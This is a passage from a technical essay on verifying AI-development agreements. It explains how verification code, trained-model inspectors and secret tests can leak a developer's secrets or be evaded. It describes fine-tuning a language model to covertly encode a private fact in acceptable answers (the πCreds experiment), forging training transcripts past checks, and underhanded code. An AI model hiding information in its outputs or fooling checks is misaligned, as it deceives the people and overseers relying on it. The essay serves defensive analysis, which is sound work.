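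In the example of the three numbers, this auditor would always refuse to give the largest number once it had given the sum, because the three numbers could always be equal. In the compute example, it would refuse the pre-training check after every run that passed the treaty check, regardless of the run's internal details. It therefore refuses many questions whose true answers would have been harmless. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes a later method that handles mixtures of sums, maxima, minima and other statistics, also without revealing information through refusals.

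The order of the checks also matters. If the pre-training check comes first, the auditor has no reason to refuse it. But if the verdict is "yes", the auditor must then refuse the treaty check, and the treaty loses its main safeguard. An auditor for AI agreements would therefore have to treat the required checks as if they had already taken place, and test every optional check against all the verdicts the required checks could return.

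### One developer and no crowd

A statistical database protects the records of many people, and its users mostly want information about the group as a whole. Its keeper can make the totals less exact or leave some records out, because one person's record hardly changes the result. Denning and colleagues note that very large databases are easier to secure than small ones.

A training transcript belongs to a single developer, so no one else's data masks the developer's. The total that the treaty limits is itself confidential, and reporting it less precisely would protect the developer only to the extent that it made the limit harder to enforce. The database literature is therefore much more useful for understanding how leaks add up than for preventing them.

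Refusals also matter more to a verifier than to a researcher, who only loses a statistic when a hospital refuses a query. A verifier who cannot get a verdict may be facing a prover that broke the agreement. A simulatable refusal reveals nothing about the developer's design and, for the same reason, nothing about compliance. Unlike the keeper of a census, the prover has an interest in the outcome, so it should not be able to change the auditor's rules once the checks have begun.

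Denning and colleagues also assume that nobody changes the records during an attack, but a training run in progress changes every day. Those changes let the weekly check reveal the training speed.

### A log and a budget

*Secure Databases* (1979) criticises the access controls of its time because they "have no notion of a history of information already given out". Shavit's trusted cluster would have the same weakness, because without permanent storage it cannot keep a record of earlier checks.

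The two sides could keep that record in a shared log of all checks on one model. Each entry would hold the hash of the predicate's code, the threshold, the part of the transcript the program read, the date, and the verdict or refusal. The cluster could require both sides to sign a new entry before it released a result. The log should follow the training run as well as the finished model, because developers often build several models from one pre-training run. Otherwise, checks on each model's pre-training compute would look unrelated even though they all concern the same number.

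The log makes it possible to set a budget, most simply a maximum number of checks per run. Three verdicts have only eight possible combinations, so a verifier limited to three checks could only narrow the 249 candidates for the hidden width to about 31. Such a budget is also simulatable, because the decision to refuse a fourth check depends only on how many came before it.

Counting checks is a crude measure, though, because a check that the prover is certain to pass counts the same as one whose result rules out half the possibilities. The verifier would also have to save some checks until late in the run, since the prover can break the rules with less fear of discovery once none remain.

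In *Dynamically Enforcing Knowledge-based Security Policies*, Hicks and his colleagues describe a budget based on the questioner's knowledge instead. The data owner estimates what the questioner knows at the start and updates the estimate after each answer. If an answer could push that knowledge past a set threshold, the owner refuses the question. To keep refusals from leaking information, the method checks the threshold against every possible secret, as a simulatable auditor does. Exact tracking becomes impractical for long sequences of complex questions, so the method uses faster but less precise approximations.

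This kind of budget would suit AI agreements better than a simple count, since a check with an expected result would use up almost none of it. But it requires a good guess about what the verifier already knows, which a rival government has good reason to hide. A cautious prover might use both kinds of budget and stop when either runs out.

Someone also has to run the log and settle disputes about it. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* calls such questions process problems and expects the same ones to arise whether METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, audits a friendly company or two distrustful states check each other.

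### Verifiers who compare notes

A separate budget for each verifier would fail if the verifiers shared their results. Eight fixed questions are enough to find a hidden width, so eight allied governments could each ask one. Each would learn at most one bit from its own check, but together they would know the exact width. Three allies with three checks each could also find it.

The budget therefore has to apply to the run, and all verifiers must share it. If they all receive every verdict, they have no reason to check the same question twice. But a government friendly to the prover could use up the shared budget on pointless checks. The verifiers would need to agree on which checks to make, which rival states may find difficult.

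A common budget also covers only the parties that have agreed to it. A domestic regulator may hold its own records of the same run, customers may have received attestations about the model, and the developer may have published details to reassure the public. Before accepting a new check, the developer has to compare it with all of this information as well as with the log. For example, if it has announced that post-training took 5 per cent of the run's compute, a verdict that post-training took more than 0.05 × 10²⁶ operations also shows that the whole run took more than 10²⁶.

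## How verification code can ask more than it says

Suppose the prover and the verifier have agreed on one rule: training a model may take at most 10²⁶ operations. The verifier's programmers write a predicate to test it, and the prover reads the code before loading its transcript. A faithful predicate is short:

```
def check(t):                    # t is the training transcript
    total = sum(operations(step) for step in t.steps)
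    return "pass" if total <= 1e26 else "fail"
```

The function `operations` works out the total amount of arithmetic in a training step from the recorded code and settings. It has to read the hidden width, the number of layers and other secrets, but two runs with the same total always get the same verdict, however different the models are. A reviewer can formally test whether a program has this property.

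Sahraei and Avestimehr (2020) note in *Info-Commit* that even a zero-knowledge computation reveals whatever the function's output implies about the private input. Programmers can change what the output reveals by slightly changing the function.

Suppose a developer's training run took 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and its model has a hidden width of 12,288. The developer has kept the agreement and passes the faithful program's check. Several small changes to the program, each with a plausible purpose, would make the verdict depend on something other than the total number of operations.

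### A condition presented as a sanity check

Programs often test their inputs before using them, so a reviewer expects to see a few lines like these before the count:

```
if hidden_width(t) > 8192:       # reject implausible settings
    return "fail"
```

The developer now fails the check. A "pass" would have shown that the run was within the limit and that the width was at most 8,192. A "fail" means that at least one of these conditions was not met. But a verifier who has counted the developer's chips may already know that the run was within the limit, in which case the verifier learns from the "fail" that the width is above 8,192.

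A comparison with 8,192 is easy to spot, but a verifier could disguise a question about width. Many chips store each number in two bytes, so a token's list of numbers takes up twice as many bytes as the model's width. A condition that rejects any list whose size is not a multiple of 1,024 bytes looks like a test of memory layout, but it fails every model whose width is not a multiple of 512. Of the 249 candidate widths in the earlier search, 63 would pass, so the result reveals 0.82 bit.

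A reviewer should therefore look for any condition that can cause a "fail" before the program compares the total with the limit, and ask whether a run within the limit could trigger it.

### A number that differs from the agreed limit

The verifier can also leave the structure alone and change the arithmetic:

```
OVERHEAD = 1.07                  # allow for operations the logs miss
return "pass" if total * OVERHEAD <= 1e26 else "fail"
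```

A reviewer who searches for the agreed limit will find it in the right place, but the code now fails any run above about 0.935 × 10²⁶ operations, including a legal run of 0.95 × 10²⁶. Raising the factor to 1.3 would lower that threshold to 0.77 × 10²⁶, and our developer would fail too. By adjusting the factor in each new version, a verifier could run a binary search for the developer's total, and each change would look like a correction to the accounting.

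Such corrections can be genuine. One implementation problem Baker and colleagues list is how to count compute when a run duplicates operations, and two honest engineers could easily choose different correction factors.

The factor doesn't have to appear in the code. If the program reads it from a settings file, the verifier can change it after the prover has finished its review, and an attestation that covers only the program won't change. The reviewer should calculate the total at which the verdict changes, and check that the approved hash covers every file the program reads.

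### Tolerances and rounding that depend on a secret

The program needs a tolerance for hardware noise when the cluster compares a repeated stretch of training with the prover's record. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the repeated weights and the reported ones, then divide it by the average distance the weights moved during that stretch. The stretch passes if the ratio is below a fixed number, ε. A higher ε rejects fewer honest runs but lets more forgeries through.

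How far the weights moved is itself a secret, but dividing by it is fair, because every model then faces the same relative standard. In this variant, the standard itself changes with a secret:

```
tolerance = 0.02
if hidden_width(t) > 8192:
    tolerance = 0.00002          # wide layers average out noise
if mismatch(rerun, reported) > tolerance:
    return "fail"
```

Suppose ordinary hardware noise gives a mismatch of about 0.005. Honest runs of narrower models then pass, while those of wider models fail. The failure also looks like evidence of a forged transcript, which is a worse accusation than exceeding a compute limit. The reviewer can see from the code that the tolerance depends on the width, but not whether 0.00002 is too strict. Finding that out requires measuring honest runs on both sides of the width where failures begin.

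Rounding can have the same effect:

```
width = next_power_of_two(hidden_width(t))   # chips reserve memory this way
```

If the program counts operations using the rounded width, our developer's width of 12,288 becomes 16,384. Operations rise roughly with the square of the width, so the count rises by a factor of 1.78, from 0.8 × 10²⁶ to about 1.42 × 10²⁶, and the run fails. A run with the same true total and a width of exactly 16,384 passes. At this total, the program fails any model whose width is more than about 11 per cent below the next power of two. Rounding the final total would be much safer, because it would treat all runs with the same total alike.

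### Choosing which part of the run to inspect

Because the cluster repeats only a few stretches of training, the program needs a rule for picking them. Choi and colleagues suggest repeating the suspicious ones. For example, a verifier can look for outliers in the model's error on data held back from training. A rule that picks stretches by their content can also reveal that content:

```
chosen = [s for s in t.stretches if s.uses_reinforcement_learning]
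if len(chosen) < 20:             # too few to sample reliably
    return "fail"
rerun(random.sample(chosen, 5))
```

If the transcript has 1,000 stretches, a "fail" for an otherwise compliant run means that reinforcement learning took up less than 2 per cent of them. The condition looks responsible because a sample does need to be large enough to be informative.

The choice of stretches can also leak without affecting the verdict. If our developer's model has 80 layers, each copy of its weights takes up about 290 gigabytes, so a small cluster may not have room for all 1,000 copies. The prover would then deliver only the copies for the chosen stretches. Suppose the rule picks the stretch with the highest *learning rate*, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. Inspectors who see which copy the prover delivers learn when the learning rate peaked. Knowing which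 of the 1,000 stretches was chosen can reveal almost 10 bits, compared with at most one for a pass-or-fail verdict.

The two sides can prevent both leaks by choosing the stretches at random after the prover has handed over its hashes, but this makes forgeries harder to catch. If a prover forged 50 of the 1,000 stretches, repeating ten at random would expose at least one forgery only about 40 per cent of the time, while a good rule for spotting suspicious stretches might find one immediately.

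### Lists of forbidden configurations

Some network designs might cause the program to undercount operations, and a verifier could reasonably refuse to accept them:

```
if hash(settings(t)) in BLOCKED:     # designs that fool the counter
    return "fail"
```

Each entry in the list also works as a guess at the prover's settings, and a "pass" rules out every guess at once. The leaked document example had about 3.2 million combinations of width, layers and reinforcement learning. If all were equally likely, a list of half of them would give the verifier one full bit of information. The hashes for that list would take up only about 50 megabytes.

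Storing the entries as hashes hides them from a casual reader. The prover can hash its own settings to check whether they are on the list, but if it objects only when they are, the objection reveals that they are. The prover can do better by hashing every plausible combination of settings, as an attacker would to recover a four-digit number, and so recovering the whole list. If the list covers every width above 8,960 and none below it, it has little to do with miscounting.

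The reviewer should ask for readable entries, each with an example of a run that the program would count wrongly. Lists for rules about training data need the same scrutiny. A list of banned documents could include a few pages from an ordinary text collection, and a match would show that the developer probably trained on that collection.

### Fields the rule does not need

A program may reject a transcript because something is missing:

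```
for field in ["steps", "layers", "hidden_width", "reward_model"]:
    if field not in t:
        return "fail"            # incomplete transcript
```

A reward model is a separate model that scores the main model's outputs during reinforcement learning. A developer who trained without one has nothing to enter in the reward model field, so the verdict depends on its training method. The developer could avoid this by entering "none" in any field that does not apply, as long as no later line of the program treats "none" differently from other entries.

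Unnecessary fields are risky even if they never affect the verdict, because they bring more secrets into the cluster, where some other flaw might expose them. If one program does everything, it is hard to tell which fields are unnecessary. Repeating a stretch of training requires nearly all the settings, possibly including details of the hardware and software, while counting operations requires far fewer. If the verifier's programmers write a separate program for each job, the reviewer can check whether each program's job requires the fields it uses.

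### Outcomes other than pass and fail

All the variants so far return only "pass" or "fail". Real programs also have to deal with inputs that their authors did not expect:

```
try:
    total = count_operations(t)
except UnsupportedLayer:
    return "unsupported configuration"
except Exception:
    return "error"
```

With four possible outcomes, the program can reveal up to two bits instead of one. "Unsupported configuration" shows that the model contains a type of layer that the verifier's programmers didn't know about or left out, which would be useful information to a rival. An error message that quotes the line number or the offending value could reveal much more.

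A crash is also an outcome, even if no line of code mentions it. Suppose the program copies one of the network's tables of weights, with as many rows and columns as the hidden width, into a buffer of 2²⁷ bytes. At two bytes per entry, the table for a width of 8,192 fills the buffer exactly. The table for any wider model overflows it, and the program crashes. The code never compares the width with anything, but the crash still reveals that the width is above 8,192. (A program that merely slowed down would leak the same fact through its run time, which is a separate problem.)

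The reviewer therefore has to list every way the program can end and work out which transcripts lead to each ending. Reporting every abnormal ending as a "fail" limits the leak to one bit, but it also fails a compliant developer whose model is unusual. If the verifier treats errors as harmless, a dishonest prover could damage its own transcript to get an "error" instead of a "fail". Baker and colleagues discuss a similar problem with provers who refuse to cooperate, and suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a procedural violation.

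### Selective failure

Cryptographers call leaks through errors *selective failure*. One party sends another something that works for some values of the recipient's secret and fails for the rest, then watches whether it fails.

The encrypted programs that Alice and Bob used earlier are vulnerable to this. To run Alice's program, Bob needs a key for each binary digit of his input. Alice offers two keys for each digit, one for 0 and one for 1, and a protocol lets Bob take one without showing her which. A dishonest Alice can replace the key for 1 with junk. Bob notices nothing if his digit is 0, but if it is 1, he cannot finish the calculation. He then stops, as an honest participant should when something goes wrong, and Alice learns the digit. *Reuse It Or Lose It* (2015), a paper on making such calculations more efficient, lists this among the well-known attacks and puts the leak at up to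 one bit.

The same attack works on *private information retrieval*, which lets someone fetch a record from a server without the server learning which record it was. *Authenticated private information retrieval*, by Colombo, Nikitin and colleagues, explains how an obvious defense against false records makes this unsafe. The database's owner signs each record, and the client checks the signature. The server can then guess which record the client wants and corrupt only that one. The check fails only if the guess is right, and the server may be able to tell whether it failed from what the client does next.

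Colombo and colleagues therefore require that the client's choice stay private even if the server learns whether the client rejected the answer. In their schemes, a server that misbehaves causes a rejection whichever record the client wanted. This protection can add little time. When two servers that did not collude each held a full copy of a directory of 3.5 million encryption keys, a lookup took 1.11 seconds with the protection and 1.10 seconds without it. Dietz and Tessaro, in *Fully Malicious Authenticated PIR*, call the requirement "privacy with abort" and point out that the earlier schemes assume somebody has honestly committed to the database at the start.

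*Oblivious Transfer is in MiniQCrypt* (2020), a paper on quantum cryptography, repairs a protocol with the same flaw. The flaw let a cheating sender make the receiver abort if the first digit of the receiver's secret was 0 and continue if it was 1. The repaired protocol requires the sender to prepare many copies of its encrypted program, which the receiver checks in a way that does not depend on the secret.

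Verifiers and provers could apply the same principle to the trusted cluster by testing a predicate on invented transcripts before the prover loads the real one. If the invented models cover every width from 128 to 100,000, a predicate whose buffer is too small will crash during testing, which reveals nothing about the prover's own model. If the prover instead waits for the real run to crash and then asks for a larger buffer, it reveals that its model is too wide for the original one.

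### Why honest programmers write the same code

Whoever added the signatures in the example may have meant no harm. A programmer who has tested a counting program only on small models might choose a buffer of 2²⁷ bytes without thinking about it, and reporting "unsupported configuration" is good practice in most software.

Verifiers also have reason to be suspicious because provers can cheat subtly. Choi and colleagues describe provers who choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or who construct training data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction. Statistical tests on the starting weights are too loose to rule out the first trick. Baker and colleagues say that better tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run are an open research problem, so honest verifiers are likely to propose more plausibility checks over time. If some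 of these checks are trained models, reviewers will not be able to read the conditions they test for.

Plausibility checks are a particular problem for developers with new secrets. An outlier test flags runs that differ from what the verifier considers normal. A developer who has found a better optimiser may have an error curve unlike anyone else's, and a rival who saw the run fail would know there was something to look for. Even a verifier that only wants to catch forgeries therefore learns most about the runs with the most valuable secrets.

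Reading code does not always show whether the programmer meant it to leak something. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) confirms that malicious code can look benign to human reviewers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* reports that the 2015 contest asked programmers for innocent-looking arms control code with a hidden malicious function, and that the judges gave credit for faults the programmer could plausibly deny were deliberate. The winning program could have led an inspector to accept a fake warhead as real. A verifier could use the same skills to write verification code that secretly leaks a prover's information.

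The prover is usually better off reporting an extra check as a bug than as attempted spying, because the leak is the same in either case and an honest verifier can fix it without having to defend itself. The history of the fixes is better evidence of intent than any single version. Honest mistakes should affect a variety of quantities. If one version fails models wider than 8,960, the next those wider than 12,928, and the next those wider than 11,008, someone is probably searching for the width.

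### Telling a necessary check from a probe

A necessary plausibility check stops a particular way of breaking the rule without getting caught. If the verifier cannot describe a cheating run that would pass without the check, the prover has good grounds to refuse it. But even a check with a good purpose can be written so that it reveals a secret, and there is often another version that does the same job without revealing one:

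| What the verifier fears | Check that serves the purpose | Probe that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| The prover understates the width to lower the count | The declared width matches the size of the saved weight tables | The declared width is at most 8,192 |
| The prover leaves out part of the run | Each stretch starts from the weights at which the previous one ended | The transcript has at least 900 stretches |
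| The prover invents saved copies of the weights | A repeated stretch matches within a tolerance fixed for all models | The tolerance gets stricter for wide models |
| The prover supplies a damaged file | The file matches its hash | The file is larger than 250 gigabytes |

The checks in the middle column compare the prover's records with each other, with a repeat of the training, or with an earlier commitment. An honest training run passes these checks whatever its design. The probes instead compare a secret with a number that the verifier chose.

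Some useful checks need such a number. A test for outliers needs a definition of "unusual", and any definition will catch some honest runs. The two sides could set it using public models, so that the verifier cannot aim it at the prover's design. They could also use the test only to decide which stretches of training to repeat. An unusual run would then be checked more closely inside the cluster, but would still pass if the repeated training matched. This works only if the verifier cannot see which stretches the program picked or how many, so the cluster should repeat the same number of stretches for every run.

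## Checks made by a trained model and checks kept secret

A prover who reads ordinary verification code can find the line that requests too much information, even if the verifier has disguised it as a sanity check. Verifiers have good reasons to want two kinds of check that can't be reviewed this way. In the first, a trained model gives the verdict, and nobody can tell from its billions of weights what it responds to. In the second, the verifier keeps the check secret, because a prover who had seen it could prepare for it.

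### Why some checks need a trained model

Ordinary code can add up operations, but it cannot decide whether a document teaches somebody to carry out a cyberattack, because no list of words or patterns separates such a document from a lecture on computer security. Checking a rule about the content of training data therefore requires judgment, and a trained model can read far more text than people can.

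Baker and colleagues suggest several uses for such models. A capable model could check samples of the prover's data or code for signs that they were designed to fool the verifier. The verifier could also test how well an existing model predicts the prover's data, which indicates how closely the data resemble that model's training text. A classifier could instead use only measurements such as a data centre's power draw to tell whether the chips were developing a model or running a finished one, but Baker and colleagues think this would be too coarse to settle most questions of compliance.

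*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a classifier for models already in use. One country builds the classifier, and another must run it on its models' inputs and outputs. The classifier returns only "permitted" or "not permitted", and a multinational committee with no outside connection could inspect the rejected items.

The short reply protects the second country well if the classifier checks only one item. If it reports on every item, a service with a million requests a day could send the first country up to a million bits a day. The committee is another risk, because its members read in full the texts that the classifier rejects. If the first country had also trained the classifier to reject any text that mentioned a certain military project, the committee would receive those texts, and the second country might see nothing odd about the number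 of rejections.

The choice of reference model also matters in the prediction test. Suppose the verifier trained this model mainly on one collection of text. The model will predict the prover's data unusually well if the prover trained on that collection, so a test of whether the data look normal also reveals where some of the data came from.

### Hiding a secret in an acceptable answer

In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) built and then attacked a check that relies on a language model. Their system issues certificates about people's private records. The model reads the records of one person, called the prover, inside protected hardware and answers one question. The hardware signs the answer, and the verifier sees the answer but not the records. For example, someone who has bought espresso equipment for years could get a certificate of expertise to use when reviewing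 coffee machines.

Anyone can read the question, because it is a prompt in plain English. The verifier may, however, want to adapt a public model to its own subject by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. It could choose the examples so that the model's answers also carry a fact about the prover that the question never mentions. Breckenridge and colleagues call this the Authenticated Covert Predicate Poisoning problem and define it as follows:

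- *x* is the prover's records, and *T*(*x*) is a secret about them, either 0 or 1.
- *f*\*(*x*) is the set of answers that would be acceptable for those records.
- The verifier chooses the fine-tuning examples. Each one pairs some records with an answer, and the answer must be acceptable for those records.
- The fine-tuned model reads the records of a person picked at random and gives an answer *y*. The verifier sees *y* and makes a guess *b* at the secret.

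The attack succeeds if

$$y \in f^*(x) \quad \text{and} \quad b = T(x).$$

The answer and the examples both have to be acceptable. The prover reads the answer before passing it on, and the fine-tuning data and resulting weights are public, so anyone can look for wrong examples. The verifier in this definition cannot swap the base model or rewrite the prompt. Breckenridge and colleagues expect that an attacker who could do so would be only modestly stronger, since fine-tuning is already powerful.

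The attack needs a question with several acceptable answers, such as "How much does this person know about electronics?" When the researchers asked three leading models a question of this kind, the models' scores for the same shopper differed by one or two points out of ten. A poisoned model can choose among the acceptable scores according to the secret, and no single score will look wrong. It can't hide information in its answer to "Is this person over 18?", which has only one right answer.

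### What the attack recovered

The experiment used real Amazon purchase histories. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rated each shopper's familiarity with electronics and technology from 0 to 100. Any score within 5 points of the unmodified model's score counted as acceptable.

The verifier tried to learn either whether the shopper was a man or whether the shopper had bought a Labubu doll, a collectible toy that stood in for any purchase a person might want to keep private. The researchers inserted the doll into the shopping histories at random points. Each secret was true of half the shoppers, so a blind guess would be right 50 per cent of the time.

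The poisoned model hid the secret in the last digit of the score, which was 0 for "no" and 5 for "yes". If the original score was 63, a woman would get 60 and a man 65. The new score always stays within the tolerance, because every whole number is within 5 of a number ending in 0 and of one ending in 5. For each secret, the researchers fine-tuned one model this way on 1,000 shoppers. They also fine-tuned a second model with no tolerance limit, which answered 0 or 1.

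| Secret | Correct guesses without the tolerance limit | Correct guesses with scores within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the shopper was a man | 97–100% | 55–65% |
| Whether the shopper had bought the doll | 85–95% | 45–55% |

The ranges cover purchase histories of different lengths. If wrong guesses are equally likely in both directions, a guess that is right 97 per cent of the time gives 0.81 bit of information. A guess that is right 65 per cent of the time gives about 0.07 bit, and one that is right 55 per cent of the time gives less than 0.01 bit.

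Fine-tuning easily taught the model to report a secret without the limit, but with it the model mostly failed to hide the secret in the score. Breckenridge and colleagues think this is because a score is a single number with few acceptable values, so the model has to change its behaviour a lot to control the last digit. Other researchers had earlier hidden whole secret keys in a model's free text, where many different words are equally natural at each point.

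The second row is weaker evidence than the first. The shopper's gender always came at the start of the records, but the doll could be anywhere in a long list. The model may have failed to notice the doll, in which case the tolerance limit was not what protected the secret.

Breckenridge and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound and "not strong evidence" that their system keeps records private. They tried one way of hiding the secret within the limit, on one small model, and a government could try many more. The records were shopping histories, not training runs, so the experiment doesn't show how well a poisoned model would pick out a reward model or an unusual optimiser from a transcript. It does show that the number of acceptable answers matters a great deal.

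Leaks also accumulate if many certificates are based on the same private records. If 21 certificates each revealed the same secret with 65 per cent accuracy, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 92 per cent of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

### Borderline cases in a pass-or-fail check

A poisoned model can hide less information in a pass-or-fail verdict than in a score out of 100. If a run clearly keeps or clearly breaks the rule, only one verdict is acceptable, so the model can hide something only when an honest judge might have given either verdict.

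A model that checks training data makes thousands of judgements before it reaches a verdict. Suppose a treaty allows at most 1 per cent of training documents to contain attack code, and the cluster samples 10,000 documents. A run passes if the classifier flags no more than 100. If 50 of the documents clearly contain attack code and another 200 are borderline, the classifier can flag any number from 50 to 250 without making a clear error. If the verifier saw the count, it could learn more than seven bits. If it sees only the verdict, it learns at most one bit, but a poisoned classifier can still choose which bit to reveal.

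A developer with 5 clear cases and 20 borderline ones is safe from this, because the count cannot reach 100, whatever the classifier does. Staying well inside a limit therefore protects a prover from a poisoned model. It also makes the verdict of an honest check less informative.

Breckenridge and colleagues think the most reliable defence is to remove every field that isn't needed to answer the question, since a model cannot encode what it never reads. For training data, this means giving the classifier one document at a time, without file names, dates or settings. The classifier then cannot reveal the hidden width, but it could still reveal which collections the prover used. The text may show which collection a document came from, and the classifier could flag borderline documents more readily if they come from a certain collection.

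Removing fields is harder if the model has to read the prover's code, because training code usually contains or refers to the settings. If the rule doesn't concern the numbers in the code, the cluster could replace them with placeholders before the model reads it.

The other defences all have drawbacks. A scale from 0 to 10 leaves less room to hide a secret than one from 0 to 100, but it also gives less information. According to earlier research that Breckenridge and colleagues cite, further fine-tuning on honest examples tends to remove this kind of hidden signal, though a verifier may object if the other side retrains its inspector. Tools for studying the inner workings of neural networks can detect a model encoding information without looking at its output, but they need access to the weights. The πCreds experiments did not test any of these defences.

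### When provers manipulate the model

A prover can also exploit a trained model. Breckenridge and colleagues tested whether shoppers could change their expertise scores by buying a few more things. On a ten-point scale, the model's scores for unaltered purchase histories differed by an average of 0.45 points from the nearest score given by three leading models. Adding $20 of well-chosen purchases, about 5 per cent of a typical shopper's spending, widened the gap to 1.24 points, and adding $100 widened it to 1.75. Inserting text directly into the input, which a real shop's records would not allow, could move the score as far as the attacker wanted without buying anything.

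One remedy would be to make the model explain its score, which would make suspicious purchases easier to spot. But the explanation would be free text, and other researchers have hidden whole keys in free text. Breckenridge and colleagues expect such attacks to become feasible if a certificate includes an explanation. The parties to an agreement on AI would face the same choice after a failed check. Investigators would want to know why the classifier had rejected a run, but a written reason could reveal far more of the developer's secrets than the verdict did.

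Trained models also make mistakes that ordinary code does not. In the baseline tests, the best of eight small open models found the highest price in a list of 50 purchases only 83 per cent of the time. A few lines of code can do this perfectly. An agreement should therefore use a trained model only for rules that need judgement, and ordinary code for checks such as counting training operations.

### Why verifiers want secret tests

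A verifier that uses a trained model as its inspector may not want to share the model's weights with the prover, who could steal them. Baker and colleagues treat this as one case of a wider problem in which the verifier's tests, like the prover's records, can contain private details.

Shavit argues for secrecy when discussing how a verifier can tell a genuine transcript from a forged one. An ideal test would accept every genuine transcript and make a convincing forgery infeasible, but no such test exists yet. The prover in his setting also has advantages over an ordinary forger, because it knows what the true run looked like and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than the run took. Verifiers therefore have to rely on rules of thumb, such as checking that the starting weights look random.

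If the prover knew these rules, it could test a forgery against them in its own data centre and adjust it until it passed. But it has to commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will run. Shavit suggests that verifiers could build up secret collections of tests, comparing them with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and does not disclose all its methods. Secrecy might let even imperfect tests deter cheating, since he assumes the prover breaks a rule only if it can still appear compliant.

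Keeping its tests secret could help a verifier catch forgeries. Suppose the verifier has ten tests, and each has a 20 per cent chance of catching a forgery made by a prover who didn't know about that test. If the tests are independent, at least one will catch the forgery 89 per cent of the time. A prover who knew all ten could try to defeat them one by one.

The argument is weaker for tests of whether a genuine run followed the rules. A developer is entitled to know that the limit is 10²⁶ operations, and knowing it does not help the developer hide a larger run. For tests of dangerous abilities, the developer should know which abilities the agreement forbids, but if it also knows the exact questions, it can train the model to get them wrong.

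Baker and colleagues suggest that the best approach may be to vet some details of the checks publicly and keep others confidential. Publishing details lets outsiders stress-test them and both parties trust them, but it also helps provers find ways around the checks, especially if there has been no time to make the checks airtight. Harack and colleagues include "Transparent infrastructure; secret test content" in their list of best practices.

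### Three answers to the prover's worry

In a footnote, Baker and colleagues ask how a prover who cannot see the verifier's questions can be sure the questions will not extract too much information, and they offer three answers.

Even when the tests are secret, the prover can confirm that they output very little, such as a pass or fail. This limits how much information each test reveals, but not which information, and eight well-chosen tests are enough to find a hidden width. Secrecy also removes a safeguard. Baker and colleagues note elsewhere that a prover who knows the tests may be able to work out part of what the verifier should learn, and check that nothing else leaves the cluster. For example, a developer that knows the test and used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations under a limit of 10²⁶ expects a pass, so it would know from a fail that something is wrong with the test.

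The second answer is that the approved program can restrict what the tests do. For example, it might let them run the model but not read individual weights. This is the best of the three answers because it protects the prover whatever the hidden test contains. A test limited to the model's replies cannot find the width by measuring the tables of weights. But the replies can still reveal information. Models memorise some of their training data, so a test that asks a model to continue a passage may show whether the developer trained on it.

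The third answer is for the verifier to disclose more of its tests. This lets the prover check them but also makes them easier to cheat.

### A public program with secret questions

Publishing the program and hiding only the questions looks like a good compromise. The program might be as simple as this:

```
def check(model, questions):     # the questions come from the verifier
    right = sum(is_correct(model(q.text), q.answer) for q in questions)
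    return "pass" if right <= 500 else "fail"
```

An agreed rule might let a model answer at most half of 1,000 dangerous questions correctly. The prover can read every line of the check and find nothing wrong, but the verifier still chooses the questions. It could submit 500 that any model gets right and 499 whose listed answers are wrong, which a model will almost never match. The last question could be to complete a sentence from a text collection the verifier is curious about. The model then scores 500 or 501, so the verdict depends on whether it knows that sentence.

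The program now tests a property of the prover's training data, though its code has not changed. An attestation would confirm that the agreed program ran and, if it also covered a hash of the questions, that the verifier had not switched them, but it would not reveal the questions' content. Harack and colleagues describe a "Who watches the watchers?" problem with privacy-preserving evaluations. The verifier's data need checking as much as its code.

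The cluster could make this trick nearly useless by choosing 200 of the 1,000 questions at random and lowering the limit to 100. The number of easy questions would then vary by several between draws, and the probing question would decide the verdict only about once in 80 checks. An honest verifier would lose some accuracy but could still tell a very capable model from a weak one.

Random selection doesn't help if the verifier fills the whole list with probing questions. If all 1,000 are sentences from the same collection, any 200 of them will work as a probe. Someone other than the verifier therefore has to review the questions before or after the check.

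### A trial of mutual secrecy

Mutual secrecy has already been tried in practice. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used existing confidential computing hardware to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic, an AI developer, and OpenMined, which builds privacy software.

Such hardware is meant to assure the developer that the evaluator cannot copy the model, and to assure the evaluator that the developer cannot read the tests and prepare for them.

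This solves the theft problem, but the developer still cannot see what the evaluator asks. That matters little in a cooperative pilot, because a government institute that misused its questions would soon lose the developer's help. Rival states would have much less reason to trust each other.

The hardware may not be secure enough for rival states either. Baker and colleagues expect determined attackers to find ways past the current protections. They cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024. Breckenridge and colleagues add that attackers with physical access have extracted the keys that sign attestations, after which attestations signed with those keys prove nothing. A prover that extracted these keys could read the secret tests and forge the results.

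### Auditors that write their own tests

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to carry out technical tests. Programmers can fix every test in advance, which takes a lot of foresight. Human auditors can devise new tests as they go, but they have to see some intermediate results. An AI agent could do the same work and then have its memory wiped. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought this might become feasible but found it unclear when agents would be capable and reliable enough.

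An AI auditor would have both problems. Its behaviour depends on weights that the prover cannot interpret, and nobody can review its tests before it writes them. Inside the cluster, it could find the hidden width by reading the settings, without testing a series of thresholds. The prover's concern is whether the width affects the verdict.

Here, unlike with a secret list of questions, the prover can be shown what was checked. The cluster can record everything the auditor reads and every test it runs, then give the record to the prover alone. The record mostly describes the prover's own run, so the prover learns little new from it except how the auditor works. If the auditor spent its time studying the optimiser when the rule concerned training data, the prover would have good grounds for a complaint. If the auditor's methods must stay secret, a neutral party would have to read the record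 instead.

### Sealed tests

A verifier that must keep a test secret can promise to reveal it later. The verifier commits to the test with a hash, as the prover does with its transcript, and the cluster runs the test only if it matches the hash. On an agreed date, the verifier gives the test to the prover, which checks it against the hash. The verifier therefore cannot run a test that probes for secrets and later reveal a harmless one.

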